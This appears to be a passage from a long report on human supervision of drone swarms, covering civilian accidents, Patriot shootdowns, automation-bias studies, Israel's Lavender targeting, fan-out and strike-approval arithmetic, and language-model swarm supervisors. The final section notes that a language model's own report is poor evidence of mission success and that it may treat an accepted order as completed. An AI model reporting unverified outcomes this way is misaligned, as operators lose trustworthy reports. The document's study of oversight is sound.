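The industry may soon want each person to supervise more than ten drones. Zipline, another delivery company, wants permission for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). If each flight lasted 15 minutes and the company spread them evenly over 12 hours, about 2,700 drones would be in the air at any moment, and supervising them at ten per person would take 270 people on duty. A company could save a lot of money by assigning 50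 drones to each person. That might be safe on a calm day, but a sudden storm would affect many drones at once, and their supervisors would all be busy at the same time.

Crop spraying is simpler in some ways, since the drones fly low over a known field and the operator can usually keep other people out. The operator's most important job is to define that field correctly. If the boundary is off by 20 metres, every drone may follow its instructions and still spray a neighbour's crops. The operator also has to judge the wind, because spray can drift after release, and landing the drones won't stop it. One person running several drones may also have to refill tanks and change batteries, which leaves less time to notice a wrong boundary or drifting spray.

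Search-and-rescue swarms are the closest of the four to military swarms. As in the flooded valley example, the operator can easily reject a false alarm but cannot help a survivor whose picture the software never shows. Some experimental systems, such as the one Sadik and colleagues designed, add a language model.

Part 108, the new American rules for flying drones out of sight, could transform emergency response and other fields, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026). But permission to fly this way doesn't settle how many images one tired rescuer can check.

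### The Orlando accident

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday show of 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several collided soon after take-off and fell. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed heart surgery, according to his family. The company had FAA permission for the show.

The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what the crew saw. The drones weighed about a kilogram each and stood in a grid on a small peninsula. At first, about five did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted the fleet. All but two drones then showed green on every system, and the crew removed those two.

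The green lights indicated that the drones were ready to fly, even though the flight plan did not match the site. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account of the final findings, someone had entered the show's centre point about five metres off. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off.

The show's heading was also wrong by about seven degrees, which moved the flight position some 18 metres closer to the spectators. The error from a wrong heading grows with distance from the pivot. At 150 metres, a seven-degree turn moves a point by about 18 metres.

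Two other mistakes involved updates. When the crew adjusted the centre of the show, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. WDBO's account doesn't make clear whether the other two were the pair the crew had removed. If they were, the mismatch would have done no harm in the air. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had also cut its geofence buffer from five metres to one, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The old five-metre buffer reduced the safety margin, presumably because a stray drone could travel further before its motors shut off.

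The first visible sign of trouble was that the layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off. Then the drones lit up, moved towards their first picture and began to collide. One flew towards the audience. About 48 drones, nearly a tenth of the fleet, came down, including five that apparently fell into the lake.

The pilot could still have paused the show, but he had little time to intervene. He told investigators that he watched the remaining drones and their data, and considered the steps needed to pause, the flight paths and the difficulty of recovering drones already in the air. He decided it was safest to let the show continue, and the remaining drones finished it without further incident.

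The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the actual launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings independently. The second finding seems more useful for supervising large fleets, because one person under time pressure will sometimes enter a wrong number, and in a 500-drone show that can send many drones off course at once.

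The FAA suspended the company's waiver after the accident, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*. Sky Elements told the NTSB that it now allows more time for setup, gives its pilots more training and has a chief pilot or second-in-command verify the preparations. Its 2026 waiver requires a new checklist after any change that could affect the flight. The pilot must also land the show immediately after a collision that doesn't lead to a normal emergency response, so a pilot could no longer choose to continue as the Orlando pilot did. The second pilot's signature can prevent another wrong centre point only if that person measures the site again instead of reading the same laptop.

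### What differs from military use

Civilian supervisors usually have a safe default. A delivery drone can return with its parcel, and a crop sprayer can land between the rows. At worst, the delivery or spraying is delayed. An attack drone that turns back may leave a rocket launcher free to fire again, so its commander has a reason to let it continue without permission. Rescue falls in between, because grounding a search drone hurts nobody directly but may leave someone in the water. Even landing takes planning when hundreds of drones are close together near a crowd, as in Orlando.

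Civilian operators also rarely face an enemy trying to cut the radio link. Their links mostly fail because of problems such as poor coverage or faulty equipment, and the operator can prepare a response or postpone the flight. The FAA's proposed rule would still require manufacturers to protect drones from deliberate electronic interference, and operators to have procedures for lost communications. A deliberate attack could affect the whole fleet at once, and a single supervisor is least able to help when that happens.

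Finally, a civil authority can refuse to permit a flight and can investigate after an accident. Requiring permission didn't prevent the Orlando accident, but the FAA could ground the company's shows during the investigation. Each drone also carried a memory card that recorded its flight, and the NTSB's laboratory received about 42 of them. The reported test near Bakhmut left no comparable record.

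## What does a human supervisor add, and when does that fail?

Armed forces and regulators want a person to supervise a swarm because they expect that person to catch the software's mistakes. People can do this only if they have information the software lacks and the time and training to use it. The best-known failures come from the Patriot missile system and, if officers' accounts are right, from Israel's targeting in Gaza. Neither involved a drone swarm, but the people in both, much like swarm operators, had to decide quickly whether to accept a computer's assessment of something they could not see for themselves.

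### What the person is supposed to contribute

Most obviously, a human supervisor adds context. This fails when the supervisor has little more information than the computer, as happened in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. An American battery operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, tracked a British Tornado returning to base. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew decided to fire, and both airmen died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board of inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the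 crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

A supervisor can also notice that the situation has changed. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft because of its new flight path. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Flytrex pilot who brought a delivery drone back when the wind picked up had an easier task, because turning back only delayed a parcel.

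The laws of war also require several judgments before an attack. *Distinction* means telling fighters and military objects from civilians and their property. *Proportionality* rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* means taking feasible steps to verify the target and reduce the harm. In the armed valley, the operator must decide whether a vehicle is a launcher or a farm lorry, whether destroying a launcher that may have no rockets left justifies an explosion beside an occupied house, and whether to wait ten minutes for the family to leave.

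Software can help count the people near the house, but no formula determines what is "excessive". In an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, a hypothetical commander receives an AI recommendation at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The score helps with distinction at most, so the commander still has to judge proportionality and precaution in the same 90 seconds.

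Sometimes a human supervisor helps by rejecting what the system reports. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes how a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. His reasons came from outside the data on his screen. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new.

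Finally, a person can answer for the decision. Later in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile shot down an American F-18. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer directing the batteries because he had not stopped the missile after launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, calls the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The prospect of blame may make people more careful, but it can't give them information or skills they lack. This doesn't settle whether the law can fairly hold such a person responsible.

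### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, according to Hawley. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18, killing the pilot.

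The safeguard therefore acted as the trigger. A swarm operator could make the same mistake by lifting a "hold" on 20 armed drones to move them closer, without realising that the drones already have permission to attack.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine enemy missiles amid 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It shot down two of those aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. But American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so those two mistakes were 18% of the total. An operator could watch the software track thousands of aircraft safely, and reasonably come to trust it, without learning how often it was wrong when it was about to fire.

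The Army had some warning that Patriot's software misclassified targets. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that a series of tests had revealed the problem, but crew training never covered it. Instructors drilled routines and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". The Army's own board called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

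Misplaced trust was one of several causes. The Tornado's identification transponder had almost certainly failed without warning its crew, the Patriot battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its software used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but that would have put their own lives at risk if the missile on their screen had been real.

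The reviews disagree about how much a human supervisor can fix. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley is more pessimistic and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army began teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but in 2013 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. If the Army gives operators more control without more expertise, Hawley's doubts seem likely to prove right.

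### Why watching is harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 20 years before the Iraq war. She wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts the designers can't automate. They also ask someone to watch the machine, but research had already shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

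Operators' skills also fade. People who run a process by hand learn how it responds, but they lose that knowledge after years of watching a computer do it, and their successors may never acquire it. Automation usually fails when conditions are abnormal, so the person has to take over a harder job than usual with less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

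Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch after the shootdowns, described the Patriot operator's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks simulators only partly help, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they are most needed. The Army also moved operators to other jobs before they were truly proficient.

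Better software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. After a swarm has correctly labelled 500 lorries in a row, its operator may look less closely at the next one. Even an operator who does look closely may not recognise a wrong label if they have never searched a valley with a single drone.

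### Experiments on accepting AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

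After each answer, most participants received advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds, the participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

People who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching in response to the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people overconfident in it, though the differences are modest.

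The AI's advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 for guessing. It is sensible for someone who is nearly guessing to listen to a well-tested assistant. People with perfect practice scores switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

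In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), they describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier images, where a careful participant could find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those with right advice. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

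The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it because the cadets and civilians also differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and knew more about AI, though the gap remained when the researchers controlled for both. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

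Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that the cadets' scepticism did a lot of harm. It seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if it includes every easy image with AI advice, and many cadets must have already had the right answer on those images.

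The task also differs greatly from supervising a swarm. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, so we can't tell from the results how they would perform in the sixth hour of a shift. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, as with the missed survivor in the flooded valley.

### Lavender

Participants in these experiments could ignore the advice. Israeli intelligence officers had less freedom in the first weeks of the Gaza war, according to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which is based on interviews with six unnamed officers. They described Lavender as software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved general use of its lists after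 staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found it about 90% accurate.

One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. For suspected junior militants, he checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human".

What the officer checked matters more than the 20 seconds it took, although the time attracted most of the attention. A man who had been given a militant's old phone would pass this test even if it took 20 minutes. The officers said that Lavender also wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name, errors that are failures of distinction. Two of them said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which would replace a judgment of proportionality with a quota. The army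 sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there because nobody had checked in real time, which is a failure of precaution.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account. It told the Guardian that the "system" was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a January 2025 reply to The New York Times, the IDF denied giving officers sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike and said that commanders had to assess proportionality every time. Three officers had told the newspaper that some units treated a Lavender listing as confirmation. The IDF said it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols.

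RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the disputed claims without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that in both sides' accounts, software gathers the data and a person looks at the result. The two sides disagree about how thoroughly the person checks it. The army could have had a rule requiring independent examination while some officers skipped it under pressure.

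If the officers are right, the army could have checked each name for longer. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 names in a little over three weeks. One officer defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were not worth the time. That was a choice about priorities, which better software would not have changed. Longer checks would also have helped only if the analysts had reliable evidence, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Israel's digital targeting tools relied on faulty data.

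### When a person makes things worse

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If the crew had trusted the system more, they would not have shot the plane down.

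The officer who felt he added nothing to Lavender similarly said he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", because the machine worked coldly. Fear, grief and exhaustion do distort judgment, and software doesn't have them. But the people using the software choose what score is high enough to kill someone, so its lack of emotion is little protection if they are angry or hurried. The same officer said that when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings, under constant pressure from superiors to find more.

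Some attacks are also too fast for a person to handle. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires near-autonomous defence, and that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. Patriot intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged and probably the ninth. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action, though no more missiles came.

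A human supervisor reduces the number of errors only if they block more wrong strikes than right ones. Suppose the software recommends 100 strikes, ten of which are wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly blocks 5% of the right ones will, on average, block five wrong strikes and 4.5 right ones. If only one of the 100 is wrong, the same supervisor will block an average of 0.5 wrong strikes and about five right ones. As a formula, the condition is *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the supervisor catches and *f* is the share of its correct recommendations that the supervisor blocks.

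But these mistakes are not equally bad. If killing the wrong people is ten times worse than letting a launcher escape, the supervisor prevents about as much harm as they cause when the software is wrong once in 100 strikes. In the flooded valley, blocking a delivery is the worse mistake, because someone could die without the medicine, while a wrong drop only wastes a packet. So it can make sense to require approval for every strike and for none of the medicine drops, even with the same software and operator.

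### When oversight is worth having

A supervisor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the software's conclusion. The Cove suggests that the legal officer should ask whether the commander could identify the target as lawful without the AI. An operator who can call up the full video from a second drone may be able to answer that. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. Explanations alone can increase misplaced trust, which is a particular concern with fluent language models.

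The operator also needs time to use that evidence, or a safe way to wait. The Patriot crew had neither, because they thought a missile was coming for them. A drone operator is usually away from the drone and can often accept losing it, so the software can keep it circling until the operator decides. That advantage disappears if the commander sets the swarm to strike by default or gives one person more drones than they can follow.

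Expertise has to include knowing how the software fails. Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" and learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look harder. They also need to know which mode the system is in, as the F-18 case showed.

A supervisor also has to be able to refuse a strike in practice. The Cove's article tells commanders "You can say no", but an officer whose superiors are pressing for more targets will find that difficult. If the army counts approved strikes but not the bad ones that someone prevented, operators will soon learn that it prefers approval.

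Even then, the person should do the parts of the job that people do better than software. In the armed valley, software can follow 30 vehicles for hours and keep the drones from colliding. This leaves the operator to spend several minutes reviewing each proposed strike, using the wider video and a report from scouts on who lives in the house.

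## How many drones can one person supervise?

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise range from one to more than 100, mostly because researchers gave that person very different jobs. An operator can supervise a great many drones if they only tell the swarm where to search, but not many if they spend several minutes on each proposed strike.

### Fan-out

The usual estimate, called *fan-out*, depends on two lengths of time. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a drone works acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator then needs to fix its problem or give it a new task.

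Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. While that drone works alone, the operator has time to help six others, so the fan-out is seven.

Seven drones at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle, which leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the same operator could manage just under five drones.

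The formula also leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for the operator. Two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT):

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 120/40 + 1, and the fan-out drops from seven to four.

In an experiment to measure the effect of waiting, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Delays averaged 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds when a problem was waiting in a queue.

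More automation didn't always improve performance. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Another version armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even in that version, waiting cut the predicted capacity by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the comparisons are weak. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

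### Why a swarm is different

Both formulas apply to identical drones that work independently. Each drone brings the operator its own problems, so doubling the fleet doubles the work. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites an early experiment with simulated search robots, in which Olsen and Wood found that adding robots brought little benefit beyond about eight. The 2014 paper also reports tasks with no such plateau, using large swarms of very simple robots.

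An operator can exceed the limit with a swarm because one order, such as "search the valley", can go to 200 drones as easily as to 20. If an operator spends 20 seconds sending 25 drones to search a hillside, that is 0.8 seconds per drone. A fan-out of seven could then mean seven groups of 25, or 175 drones. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes the goal as letting an operator give the same objective to swarms of different sizes.

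The advantage of supervising drones as a group disappears when they need individual attention. If each drone needs help once an hour, a swarm of 100 needs it every 36 seconds on average. Many drones may also need help at the same time, such as delivery drones caught in a storm. One person can therefore supervise a large swarm only if the drones solve most of their own problems.

### The OFFSET field experiments

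The best evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, they conclude that one person can.

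The "swarm commander" worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander launched each phase of a mission plan the team had written beforehand and added "tactics", such as surveying a particular building. Software chose suitable robots for each tactic, and the robots planned their own routes and called in replacements when their batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing plays.

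Two people took turns as commander, and both had worked on the system for four years. The researchers collected data on 12 shifts, but rain forced the team to run four of them indoors with only simulated vehicles. For the other eight, in the mock town, the team planned to use between 27 and 140 real vehicles, often with simulated ones added. During a visit by officials on 16 November, the commander launched 74 real vehicles in 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all, passing 100 only because some were simulated. Both commanders worked together on the shift with 140 real vehicles.

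The researchers measured workload by recording the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these measurements into a score every five seconds, and 377 of the 12,181 scores, or about 3%, reached the overload threshold of 60. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders. In the first 35 minutes of the officials' visit, the overload rate was 16%. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical systems, emphasises that workload "repeatedly crossed an overload threshold", which is also correct because the overloads were frequent but short.

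The true rate of overload could be higher or lower than 3%. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. Watching was a large part of the job, but the visual score could not rise when the display became crowded. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart rates, and the algorithm seems to have mistaken some of that increase for physical effort. Workload scores also don't measure accuracy, and a commander can feel comfortable while missing something important.

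### What the commander did not have to do

The OFFSET commanders did not have to recognise targets. DARPA had put printed codes, similar to QR codes, around the town to represent hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and other objects. When a robot's camera read a code, software showed the commander the matching icon. A real operator would have to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel.

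The commanders did not have to watch live video either. The team had tried video in earlier exercises but found it not very useful outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that adding even a few video feeds would increase the workload, and that less reliable object recognition might too. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety hazards and told the commander which tactics to issue.

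Robots exploring underground spaces in another DARPA competition had to recognise objects themselves. One team had planned for its human supervisor to do very little, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). But in the first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported an object's type or location incorrectly. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

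At times, the OFFSET commander also had to deal with vehicles one by one, and these were the hardest moments. On one shift, the software did not reliably separate real drones from simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined". The same commander said "We were flying blind" about working with position data that arrived at least half a minute late.

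*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose developers used the final exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. These projects make it plausible that one trained person can send a very large swarm around a town, but they don't show whether that person could also check the swarm's proposed targets. Adams calls her results a "first step" towards uses such as having one person supervise 100 delivery drones.

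### Operator studies from 2026

When people have to keep track of individual drones, the numbers are much smaller. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to respond to GPS failures and collision warnings, and could change routes or take manual control. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

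| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. Their results seem to support five better than ten, because nearly all the loss of awareness came between five drones and ten. One pilot said that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". The study had only six participants, so the averages are rough.

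Total output rose with fleet size, so it gave little sign of the problem. Multiplying the points per drone by the number of drones gives about 200 points for the smallest fleet, 380 for the middle one and 480 for the largest, out of 532 available. A manager who looked only at output would choose the largest fleet, 15 drones. But with that many, pilots knew much less about which drones were in trouble, and they mostly stopped trying to improve the plan and just responded to alerts.

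Sudden changes in a swarm's size can also affect its supervisor. For *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying together. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Viewers were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. After a small decrease, they tended to report a higher workload than the new size alone would explain. Real software could easily report a missing drone, so the task only tests how well people keep track of a group. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for every job.

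Some engineers hope that language models will reduce the workload, but *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), for example, reports 255 simulated missions and no tests with human operators.

### The queue for strike approvals

Suppose the operator in the armed valley must approve every strike. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements from a real swarm.

If each of the 100 drones proposes a target every 20 minutes, the operator receives five proposals per minute. At 30 seconds per review, that is two and a half minutes of work every minute. After 20 minutes without a break, the operator has reviewed 40 proposals and 60 are waiting. The next proposal will wait half an hour, and if the target is a mobile rocket launcher, it will probably have left by then.

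The number of drones one person can serve is

*N* = *u* × *P* / *R*

where *u* is the share of time the operator can be busy, *P* is the time between proposals from one drone and *R* is the time per review. With *u* at 70%, *P* at 1,200 seconds and *R* at 30 seconds, one person can serve 28 drones. If the reviews take six seconds, the same person can serve 140.

| Time per review | Drones one person can serve | Reviewers needed for 100 drones |
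|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 140 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 28 | 4 |
| 2 minutes | 7 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 36 |

One order can steer any number of drones, but each proposed strike needs its own review, so the work of approving strikes carefully grows with the number of proposals. An army could truthfully report that one person approves every strike by a 100-drone swarm, but at this rate of proposals that person would have about eight seconds for each. Kahn and colleagues gave their participants about as long just to classify an aircraft. Rushing also makes automation bias harder to resist.

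Even 28 drones may be too many if the targets are time-sensitive. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which uses similar arithmetic for one person helping several robots, notes that an average workload doesn't limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long they wait. If proposals arrive at random and every review takes 30 seconds, standard queueing theory predicts that proposals will wait an average of 35 seconds when the operator is busy 70% of the time, and 135 seconds at 90%. If the swarm finds a convoy and proposes ten targets at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes before its review begins.

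The calculation depends heavily on how often the drones propose something. If each does so once every two hours, one person can give 30 seconds to every proposal from 168 drones. A larger swarm also doesn't necessarily produce more proposals. If the valley contains three launchers, 100 drones may find them sooner than 20 would, but the person still has only three to review, provided the software merges duplicate sightings and raises few false alarms. Careful approval is therefore most realistic when targets are rare and distinctive, and least realistic in a crowded battle.

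An army that wants faster approvals can add reviewers. Four people could give each proposal 30 seconds while a fifth steers the swarm, so 100 drones would still need only five people. The army can also use software to rank the proposals, much as the system in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) rates drone alerts for people running a simulated search. Ranking helps the operator choose what to review first, but it doesn't give them more time to review the rest.

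The simplest change is to let the swarm strike unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, as in one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. Drones then no longer queue for an answer. But an operator who needs 30 seconds per review can examine only two of the five proposals that arrive each minute, and the swarm carries out the other three unreviewed.

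## How does a language model supervise a swarm, and how reliably?

A language-model supervisor sits between the operator and the swarm. Researchers have demonstrated such supervisors with up to 24 drones, mostly in simulation. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the mission. A model's own report is poor evidence that a mission succeeded.

### From a spoken order to a report

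In the flooded valley, the operator might say, "Search the farms along the river first, stay fifty metres from the power line, and tell me when you find someone."

A speech-recognition program first turns the spoken order into text. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses Whisper for this step in its rescue system, LLM-CRF. If the program writes "fifteen metres" instead of "fifty", the order still makes sense, so later steps are unlikely to catch the error.

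The language model then interprets the text, usually by filling in a form that other software can read. LLM-CRF's form has fields for the type of task, the target, the priority, the constraints and the area. The operator didn't say which farms count as along the river, so the model has to decide. Some designs fill certain gaps with fixed defaults. In *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the drones form a grid if the order doesn't mention a shape.

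Next, the model breaks the order into tasks and assigns them to drones. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan give the example order "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue". Their system, COLA, turns this into two function calls, one to send the yellow drone back to its launch point and one to transfer waypoints 25-28 to the blue drone.

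Conventional software can check each command before it reaches a drone. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) presents DroneServer, which compares every command with limits on altitude and speed, a geofence and the aircraft's current state. Each check takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Such a check could stop a drone from leaving the valley, but it can't detect that the model has picked the wrong farm.

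Commands that pass, such as "take off" or "go to this point", go to the autopilot, the software that flies each drone. The drones send back telemetry, including their position, battery level and flight mode. The model's only record is the text of the conversation, so its information about the flight is limited to what these messages contain. If a message confirms that a drone has accepted an order to fly to a farm, the model may respond as if the drone had arrived.

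TACOS makes a new plan whenever a drone fails or a new one joins, and the operator can request a new plan at any time. The system keeps a list of unfinished tasks, so if one drone fails, another can take over its tasks. Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera (2025) tested the system with up to 20 simulated drones.

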